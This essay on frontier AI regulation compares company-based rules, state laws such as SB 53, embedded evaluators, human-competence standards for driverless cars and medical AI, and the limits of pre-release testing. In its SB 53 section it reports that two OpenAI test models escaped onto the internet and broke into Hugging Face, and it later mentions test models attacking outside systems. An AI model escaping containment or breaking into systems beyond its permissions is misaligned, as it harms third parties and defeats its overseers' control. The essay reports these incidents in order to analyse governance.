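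*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual effects so far do not prove that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Its author still thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, because slowing AI could also slow work on defences against it.

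## The case for regulating the company

Legislators cannot list every use of a general-purpose model, and a rule written for one model may be out of date within months. The companies that build the most capable models change much more slowly, and each controls its own models from the first training data to the latest update. Entity-based regulation therefore applies to companies, selected by revenue, research budget or some other feature, and can cover anything they do that might cause serious harm.

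Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest argument for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Dean Ball has since worked at the White House and OpenAI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They estimate that only five to ten American firms develop frontier AI. They would regulate mainly these firms, while keeping some rules on models and uses.

They argue that rules on use burden far more people. HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects decisions about jobs, loans and other services. It defined a decision so broadly that, on their reading, a company might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

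Rules on models have a different weakness. They can miss dangers that come from how a company runs itself. A thief might steal a new training method, or a disloyal employee might disable the monitoring software, and no test of a model would reveal either risk. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a very capable model with no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has some. Each might pass a safety test alone, but the more capable model could use the weaker one's information.

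A law about models must also define what counts as a new model, which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid this problem by requiring the company to report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities in any model it is training, storing or selling. The company would also report major decisions between these reports.

### The comparison with banks

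Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, which US law regulates largely as institutions, with duties that vary by size. Drug law, by contrast, mostly regulates individual products. A pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does later, but one failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky.

A chatbot on its developer's servers is more like the bank account. The developer keeps changing the model and its safeguards, and a security failure at the company could affect every customer at once. The comparison works less well for open-weight models, because better management at the developer cannot make already downloaded copies safer.

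### Which companies the law would cover

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. They also discuss counting only spending on computing, or combining a spending test with a compute threshold. The choice matters a great deal for companies that score high on one measure and low on another. The table applies three triggers to four invented companies.

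| Company | $1 billion research trigger | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer: $20 billion revenue, $10 billion research, largest model 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | All duties | Yes |
| Newcomer: no revenue, $2 billion research, largest model 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Lighter duties only | Yes |
| Efficient developer: $2 billion revenue, $1.5 billion research, largest model 8 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No | Yes |
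| Distiller: $10 million revenue, $5 million research, largest model 2 × 10^24 FLOP | No | No | No |

Research spending is a better trigger for regulation than revenue, because a new laboratory can work on dangerous models for years before it sells anything. But revenue is easier to check because it appears in a company's accounts. A regulator counting research spending would have to decide how much of a chip's cost to include if the company uses the chip for experiments at night and to serve customers during the day.

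A company could try to avoid either test by splitting its business among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that such a split would be obvious among so few firms. SB 53 defines an "affiliate" by common control and adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

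Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer revisions than a compute threshold. They are probably right, but spending on AI is rising too, so in a few years a $1 billion threshold might cover many companies well behind the frontier.

### Leashes instead of guardrails

A law that selects the right companies must also specify what they have to do. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum argue for management-based regulation. Engineers can place a guardrail because they know where the road goes, but AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for a regulator to know the right design or result in advance. AI also needs ongoing attention, unlike a guardrail that is already in place. They compare good regulation to a dog's leash, which lets the dog explore while a person holds the other end.

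Under this approach, a firm would write down what each system is for, how people use it and how it could fail or hurt someone. It would then set procedures for its engineers, check whether those procedures work and revise them. The procedures could include attacking the system during training to find its weaknesses, and giving users a way to report harm after release. Regulators could read the plans, data and training records, and outside auditors could examine whether staff follow the procedures.

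Coglianese and Crum discuss a self-driving Uber test car that killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her, and the safety driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. They suggest that an outside reviewer of Uber's plan might have asked for more testing at night. The car already had a human driver, so a fixed rule requiring one would not have helped.

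An inspector visiting an AI developer might choose one promise from its safety plan, such as keeping hacking tests off the internet. She would find out who checks the connection, read the records of recent tests and see what staff did when a check failed. If the company had started a new kind of test since writing the plan, she would check whether it had revised the plan. Such inspections would be useful, as mistakes of this kind do happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a mistaken setting had connected hacking tests to the internet.

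Coglianese and Crum still see a place for some fixed rules. A law could require chatbots to give a crisis hotline number to anyone who asks how to harm themselves, and AI-assisted brakes can take the same stopping test as other brakes. But Coglianese and Crum also want a management plan to find the dangers nobody has written a rule for.

Evidence from other industries is encouraging. Studies found less toxic pollution in US states that made factories plan how to prevent it, and fewer illnesses after food producers had to write safety plans. But pollution and food poisoning happen often enough for researchers to count, whereas a plan to prevent an AI catastrophe could be useless for years without anyone finding out.

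### Three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all combine a company trigger with a model trigger, using nearly the same definitions. SB 53 calls a company above its revenue threshold a "large frontier developer" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a company becomes an ordinary frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model above the compute threshold. It must then report serious incidents, even if it has no revenue.

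| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

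California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes enforcement in California, New York and Illinois as nearly identical. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be at least fifteen times as large.

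The published framework is a form of management-based regulation. Enterprise AI World's *California Becomes First State to Pass Landmark AI Regulation into Law* lists what the framework must cover in California, including when the company uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft and when it will update the framework. California can fine the company for breaking its published promises.

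Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois also strengthens channels for employees to report dangers inside the company and stops its cities from passing their own AI laws. The Illinois audits may affect developers' conduct well beyond the state, because the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. But KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that the federal government may challenge or override some state AI laws.

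### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 is the only one of the three already in force. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others, describes it as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices, but it requires them to disclose those practices and gives the government some power to check them.

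The first year of California's SB 53 exposed a serious gap in what companies must disclose. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the law did not require OpenAI to report the incident, and that the company disclosed it voluntarily. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The EU's rules were broader, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the same incident was reportable under them.

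OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Its proposed amendment would cover behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. If a model escaped and only used someone else's computers, the incident might still go unreported.

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his original bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required safety testing, annual audits and a way to shut a model down quickly. It might not have prevented the escape, but an auditor might have noticed weak isolation.

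Singer and colleagues want California to collect more information about serious incidents, build its capacity to evaluate models, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They say the state still has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and which incident reports deserve attention first. The Governor's recommendations, published eight days later, go further by having the state set minimum standards itself and letting it order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If California adopts these recommendations, its law will depend much less on trusting the companies.

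### Evaluators inside the companies

While governments were still debating compulsory checks, two developers voluntarily gave outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of the evaluator METR would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. The company cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

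OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay could matter if the report concerns a model about to go on sale.

Evaluators inside a company can see what they would not learn from testing a finished model, such as how staff handle warnings or whether they skip a safety check near a deadline. They can also follow changes as they happen, which partly answers the objection that approval covers only one version of a model.

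AI evaluators have less power than bank examiners, who work for the government and can demand records by law. Evaluators see what the company has agreed to show them. METR, for example, can publish a warning, which may embarrass a company into acting, but it cannot order the company to stop. Even legal powers do not guarantee action. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had found problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

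### Paper compliance and firms marking their own work

A company can write an impressive safety plan and ignore it. Coglianese and Crum warn that firms may "go through the motions" unless someone audits them. Punishing broken promises can also encourage companies to promise less. A company that promises to test every model for six weeks can be fined for stopping after five, while one that promises "appropriate testing" risks little. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the act, SB 53, with ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague agreement.

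AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies. If four developers describe how they isolate dangerous tests and a fifth writes one vague sentence, a regulator knows to examine the fifth first. But this comparison works only if at least some companies publish useful details, and every company's lawyers will advise against doing so.

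Illinois's audits should make it harder for developers to ignore their plans, but may do less about weak plans. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes them as compliance audits, so a developer could pass by faithfully following an undemanding plan. If developers choose their own auditors, the auditors may also compete to be lenient, as Bullock predicted for Anthropic's draft bill. State minimum standards for plans would help with weak plans, and assigning auditors at random, which Anthropic suggested for important cases, would help with lenient auditors.

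California has started to build an audit industry without requiring anyone to use it. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that SB 813, signed in September, creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors. A developer that passes an audit can use it as evidence if later sued over harm, though the audit will not settle the case. A second law, AB 1405, will require auditors to register and meet standards of independence, but only from 2029, which is a long wait when models change every few months.

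Employees can reveal what an auditor misses, but only if the law protects them. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed which employees qualify. The law's main protections cover staff whose job includes addressing critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a hidden failure may have less protection.

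### Small firms and inexperienced regulators

The distiller in the table above is the hardest case for entity-based regulation, because none of the three triggers covers it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they do not have "any very good answer" for dangerous models behind the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers will still need supervision because new dangers will often appear there first, giving governments time to learn about a danger before smaller firms can reproduce it. If it does spread, a second set of company rules might cover a manageable number of smaller firms, but not thousands. Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider restricting who may possess powerful models, but they worry about personal liberty and doubt that restrictions would work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about strengthening the defences of essential services,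 which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour, but this is not a form of entity-based regulation.

Regulators also have too few people who understand frontier AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this favors regulating companies, because a small staff can follow ten firms more easily than every model or use. An inspector checking whether a company kept its promises also needs less technical knowledge than one writing a test for a new danger. But someone still has to judge whether the promises were good enough, and people who can do that can get well-paid jobs elsewhere.

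Job moves since *Trust but Verify* illustrate the shortage of expertise. One of its writers is now at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, another is at Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on the report, is at OpenAI. Evaluators inside the companies could supply some of the missing expertise, but METR is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and more laws requiring independent audits would increase demand for the same few specialists.

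## The case for judging AI by the standard of a competent human

Supporters of a human-equivalence standard want regulators to hold an AI system that does a driver's or a doctor's work to the standards society sets for drivers and doctors, and to worry much less about how its developer built it. Few inspectors understand how a frontier model works, but every profession has people who can recognise good work in it, and supporters want regulators to use that expertise. A driving examiner can see that a learner failed to stop at a crossing without knowing anything about the learner's brain.

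An AI system could go through steps similar to those a doctor does. After exams and supervised training, a doctor practises within a specialty, and a licensing board can restrict her work or end her career. A standard based on human competence would also go out of date slowly, because a new method of training AI doesn't change what counts as good driving. British law already treats a person as driving carelessly if their driving falls below what a competent and careful driver would do, and that test has stayed in use through many generations of car.

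A human standard also gives regulators something to compare an AI system's mistakes with. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser observe that most people consult AI much as they would a doctor, a lawyer or an engineer. Because human advice is often biased or wrong too, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser ask what baseline critics use when they criticise AI's faults. If a regulator bans a system that misses one tumour in a hundred when the available doctors miss five, more people will die.

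### Turning "careful and competent" into a test

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the clearest example of a human standard in law. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if it is designed to travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. The transport minister must judge safety using a published statement of principles, which must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer than they would be without self-driving vehicles.

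The government published a draft of these principles in June 2026. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) explains that a careful and competent driver is better than an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Netherlands vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver more concretely, as one good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

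The British draft turns the phrase into ten principles, most of which describe behaviour an examiner could observe. A vehicle should obey traffic laws, including temporary restrictions at roadworks. It should predict hazards, behave in ways other road users understand, respond safely to instructions from the emergency services, and drive itself only in the conditions its maker designed it for. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has helped adapt its examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. Evidence can come from simulations, test tracks and real roads.

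Some people who responded to the government wanted a numerical standard instead, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The Department for Transport decided against this because British trials are too small to produce reliable statistics, police collision records vary in quality, and crash figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. The minister will still have to publish an annual report on the whole fleet's performance.

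Britain will also consider how companies build these vehicles. A planned United Nations regulation, which could take effect in early 2027, uses almost the same human standard but also requires manufacturers to run a safety management system and to present a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe. In driving, the human standard seems likely to work alongside management-based regulation rather than replace it.

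### What Waymo's record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77), and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

The human figure starts with police crash records and traffic estimates from the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers keep only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and they give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes. They also raise the human injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. That correction favors Waymo in the comparison, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%. Other researchers can check the work, since Waymo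 publishes its data and takes its crash counts from federally required reports.

The comparison includes all human drivers, so it doesn't directly show whether Waymo's cars meet Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is very hard to calculate. If impaired and distracted drivers caused half of the human injury crashes while driving very few of the miles, excluding them would leave a human rate of about 1.9 per million miles, nearly three times Waymo's. Waymo's cars therefore probably meet the British standard for injury crashes on the streets they use now. Those streets suit them unusually well. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow.

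The figures also leave out freeways. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), three Waymo cars had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

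Waymo had already tried to solve the problem. It paused freeway trips in several cities in May, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars after at least 13 had driven into highway work zones (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). The remedy included a software update. Yet *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

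These incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have changed the 82% figure even if it had covered freeways. They still matter a great deal to people repairing the road. A learner who drove into a construction zone would fail the driving test however well she had driven until then. The British draft covers roadworks and instructions from the emergency services, so examiners who test those behaviours could catch a fault that doesn't show up in a good average.

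California also responded much as a licensing board might respond to a surgeon who is good at most operations and bad at one. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, explains that the DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its cars from freeways but still allow them on surface streets. To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond safely.

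### How many miles are enough?

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a very large fleet takes years to produce useful evidence about them. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles people drove. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no worse. The formula is

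n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where n is the number of miles, C is the required level of confidence and R is the chance of getting through any one mile without a death. With C at 95%, the top of the fraction is ln(0.05), or about −3.00. R is 1 − 0.0000000109, so the bottom is about −0.0000000109. Dividing one by the other gives about 275 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of going that far without killing anyone. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

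Waymo has driven almost that distance, but it is enough only if there are no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to nearly 580 million. If a fleet's death rate were close to the human one, it would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate that rate to within 20%. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths alone.

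Software updates make the problem worse because they change the cars while the miles accumulate. If a company's fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, split equally among ten software versions, the current version has driven only 27.5 million. From those miles alone, the company can rule out only a death rate more than about ten times the human one. To count the earlier miles as well, it must assume that none of the updates made the cars more dangerous.

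*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for system safety specialists, also argues that past driving is certain to be relevant only if nothing has changed. It favors asking how much test driving adds to the confidence that engineers already had from their precautions before the car went on the road. This is a more realistic way to judge a new version, but it requires the regulator to examine how the company designed and tested its software, and the human standard was supposed to reduce the need for that.

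Injuries provide evidence much sooner. At the rates in Waymo's comparison, human drivers would have about 104 injury crashes over 27.5 million miles, and Waymo's cars would have about 18. A regulator would quickly notice an update that made the cars as dangerous as human drivers. But Waymo's published totals combine its software versions, so they can't show whether the latest version is better or worse than the one before it.

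### Licensing AI as a clinician

Some proposals would apply the human standard to medicine by licensing AI. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs, if the state authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman et al., 2025) discusses a licence for clinical AI modelled on doctors' licences.

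The argument for a licence is that device approval works best for software with a defined purpose, such as finding strokes on brain scans, whereas a model that can discuss any symptom has a range more like a general practitioner's. A licence could list the conditions the system may treat and the warning signs that require it to refer the patient to a person. A board could start with a narrow list and extend it as results came in. The board would also need a rule for updates, perhaps like the change plans that the FDA approves along with some devices.

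Utah is testing an AI system that renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, under a January 2026 agreement with Doctronic, the health technology company that made it. The system can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed provider has already prescribed it. The trial covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medications and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Physicians check the system's decisions at first.

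The trial depends legally on officials choosing not to apply the usual rules. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a paper published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the state promised not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections.

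In early results reported by TechTarget, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Clinicians who reviewed its recommendations usually agreed. This is encouraging, but most people who ask to renew a long-standing prescription probably should get it, so even a program that approved every request would often be right. Reviewers who see the recommendation first may also be inclined to accept it. A stricter trial would have physicians decide some cases without seeing the system's recommendations, then compare their decisions with the system's.

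Serious mistakes should be rare in this kind of work, so the trial has the same statistical problem as estimating the rate of fatal crashes. If physicians checked 1,000 renewals and found no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a national service making a million renewals a year would make 3,000 dangerous errors.

Utah copied the limited scope and early supervision applied to doctors, but it left out the body that normally licenses and disciplines them. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the board wanted the trial stopped. The state instead added trials with the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and by October two large health systems, Intermountain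 and University of Utah Health, had joined the experiment, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

### AI against doctors

Microsoft published a much harder test of medical AI in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, as a doctor does, rather than choosing from a list of answers. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports the results.

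| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36%, with reference materials |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The emergency cases matter more for licensing. The journal's cases are often puzzles that a generalist would refer to a specialist, so 36% is a poor measure of how well a hospital would treat those patients. The 33-point lead on typical cases is harder to dismiss, because a competent generalist should be able to handle such cases.

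A simulated case is still easier than a patient in some ways. Real patients forget when the pain started, hide how much they drink, or get worse while waiting for a scan. Someone has to examine them, and many turn out to have nothing seriously wrong. Doctors also have to explain the diagnosis, agree on a treatment and notice when it isn't working. The study is strong evidence that MAI-DxO would pass the diagnostic part of a medical examination, but a medical board would require a person who had shown only that to work with real patients under supervision before practising alone. A similar supervised trial would be the sensible next step for the AI system.

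### When the checker is worse than the system

Many rules try to make AI safe by requiring a person to check its decisions. This works well when the person is better at the task than the machine. If the machine is better, the person will still catch some of its mistakes but may also overrule correct answers.

The table shows how this balance changes as a system improves, assuming 1,000 cases and a doctor who corrects half of the system's mistakes.

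| System's accuracy | Mistakes the doctor corrects | Correct answers from the system | Share the doctor can wrongly overrule before checking does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 800 | 12.5% |
| 95% | 25 | 950 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 5 | 990 | 0.5% |

If a system is 99% accurate, a doctor who wrongly overrules one in a hundred of its correct answers makes the results worse, even if she catches half of its errors. But the table weights all mistakes equally, so a doctor who is especially good at spotting the fatal ones could still be worth having.

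Experiments suggest that it is hard to combine doctors and AI effectively. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to OpenAI's GPT-4 while they worked on written cases. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored about 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The physicians with access to GPT-4 gained very little from it, perhaps because they had little training in how to use it.

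Doctors can also trust a system so much that their checks give patients little protection from its errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

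Relying on AI may also weaken the skills people need to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

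A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening had better results. An AI system sorted scans by risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read the riskiest. Radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings than when two of them read every scan, as is usual. The trial suggests that human involvement can remain useful if it is organised around what people do well.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, explain why many human checks on AI fail. They use "control" for preventing a failure before or while a system acts, and "oversight" for detecting failures, correcting them afterwards or giving people reasons to avoid them. A person whose job is to approve decisions a computer has already made may provide only a "veneer" of oversight. To provide effective oversight, that person must understand the system well enough to recognise a failure, and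 have the time and freedom to act on their own judgement.

For AI systems that outperform the people checking them, regulators would probably do better to require fewer but more careful checks. A hospital could ask specialists to investigate a random sample of cases in depth, including how the patients fared later. A nurse could confirm facts the system cannot see, such as whether the patient is taking the drug. Patients could appeal to a doctor who has not seen the AI's answer. Even with these checks, some bad decisions will harm patients before anyone finds the fault, but routine approval by a tired doctor wouldn't stop every bad decision either.

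### Where an AI system is unlike a practitioner

A second opinion is more useful from another doctor than from another copy of the same AI system. If two doctors each miss a disease in 10% of cases and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it in only 1%. Doctors' mistakes aren't fully independent, since they read the same textbooks, but two doctors rarely have all the same weaknesses. A second copy of a model will probably repeat the first one's mistake, so its opinion adds almost nothing.

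For example, Waymo's two November recalls each covered all 4,488 of its cars. One was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled them by hand. Supporters of the human standard can reply that copies share repairs as well as faults. Rivers reports that Waymo had fixed one problem with new software before it filed the recall. No medical board could retrain every doctor that quickly. But copies have this advantage only once the company knows what is wrong and how to fix it, and Waymo still had no final remedy for the other problem at the end of November. Regulators could limit the damage by letting a new version start with a small part of the fleet, and hospitals could get second opinions from a different model or a person.

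A second difference is that examiners can take much for granted about humans, so human examinations can be short. A British driving test lasts about 40 minutes. The examiner doesn't check whether the learner knows that a police officer's raised hand means stop, or that a cardboard box weighs less than a concrete block, because almost everyone old enough to drive knows these things. An AI system may pass the same test without knowing one of them. Similarly, a model could pass a medical exam that most doctors find very difficult and then make a mistake no medical student would.

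The best reply is to write a different exam from the human one. Some of Britain's draft principles would be odd for a person, such as staying within the limits of the vehicle's design and using comparisons with drivers representative of Britain. Simulation also lets examiners test thousands of situations instead of one drive around town. But examiners still have to think of those situations, so they would need supervised trials and reports from the road to find the ones they missed.

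The fear of losing her licence and livelihood makes a doctor careful, but a model has no career to protect, so a regulator has to penalise the company instead. Britain's Act makes an organisation answerable for each authorised vehicle, and that organisation can face civil and regulatory sanctions. Injured people can also sue. California's freeway order probably influenced Waymo more than any penalty on a single car could have.

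Disciplining the company by suspending a widely used system could do a lot of harm. When a board suspends a doctor, her patients can usually find another, but if it suspended a model that thousands of clinics relied on, there might not be enough doctors to take over, and those available might be out of practice. Regulators could restrict the system to the work it still does well, as California did, and require hospitals to keep enough staff to work without it. Keeping those staff would use up some of the money the AI was supposed to save.

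Others object that the human standard is too low. Some people told the British government that careful and competent driving was an unambitious target for cars that never drink or get tired. The Department for Transport answered that nobody had defined a higher standard that could be measured, and that waiting for one would delay safer cars. This is a good reason to start with the human standard, but not to keep it forever. Once driverless cars have far fewer crashes than careful human drivers, regulators could compare each new one with the best already on the road.

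The most dangerous abilities of frontier models have no human baseline. No competent person can advise a million strangers at once, or look for weaknesses in every hospital's computers in one night. Licensing boards rarely ask whether a chemist would help a terrorist, because a chemist can help only a few people, needs time and materials, and could go to prison. Testers can compare amateurs who use a model with amateurs who have only the internet, to measure how much danger the model adds. But professional standards can't determine how much added danger is acceptable, and approval before release lacks a threshold for this too.

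Supporters could reasonably limit the human standard to established occupations and leave catastrophic risks to other rules. They could also argue that professional norms still help to judge some frontier incidents. A careful security tester gets permission before attacking a computer, and the models that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026 fell well short of that standard. But a licensing board would normally examine a system when it was ready to start work, and those models did their damage earlier, while still in the laboratory.

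## Can tests before release predict behaviour after it?

Approval before release and the human standard both depend on tests. A regulator who clears a model, or an examiner who passes a driverless car, assumes that the system will keep behaving as it did in the test. Critics say nobody can justify that assumption for current AI, however thorough the test. Defenders reply that tests of cars and medicines also miss problems, and that a test is useful if it predicts better than a guess.

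### The argument from causal theory

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) makes the most sweeping criticism. It starts with products that governments already regulate well, such as cars. US crash tests mostly take place at 35 mph. Under Newton's second law, F = ma, the force on a car equals its mass times its deceleration. A slower crash involves less deceleration and therefore less force, so a car that protects its passengers at 35 mph should also protect them at 20. Inspectors can therefore use one crash test to predict how the car will perform in many crashes they haven't staged.

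They treat drug trials in the same way. Doctors often set a dose in proportion to the patient's weight. Pharmacology explains why weight matters, so researchers know to include patients of different weights and can use the results to predict how future patients of similar weight will respond.

Deep learning, the method behind modern chatbots, has no such theory. During training, a model learns any pattern that improves its predictions, and nobody can yet say which patterns it relies on. Some may be coincidences in the data. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator who tests a talking toy with a few requests, some of them dangerous. If every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help", a toy that refuses anything containing "help" passes the test. It may still tell a child how to build a bomb if the child's request doesn't include that word. A longer test could contain a subtler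 coincidence of the same kind, so they conclude that no test score shows how a model will behave later.

They accept that cars and drugs sometimes fail too. But they argue that those failures help scientists correct the theory and improve the next test, whereas deep learning has no theory to correct.

### How much theory do other regulators have?

Crash testing relies on physics less than this argument suggests. Newton's law gives the force on the car, but the passengers' survival also depends on the seats, belts and airbags. In the 1990s, US carmakers fitted airbags powerful enough to protect an unbelted man in a 30 mph test. Those airbags killed more than a hundred people, many of them children, in low-speed crashes, so a good result at a high speed did not guarantee safety at a lower one.

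Drug approval depends even less on known mechanisms. The FDA can approve a drug without an agreed explanation of how it works. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades while researchers have argued about its mechanism. Trial results apply to later patients mainly because those patients resemble the ones in the trial and the drug stays the same. Theory still helps researchers decide which differences between patients matter. Stanovsky and colleagues themselves say that trials rely on representative sampling and that some side effects have unknown causes.

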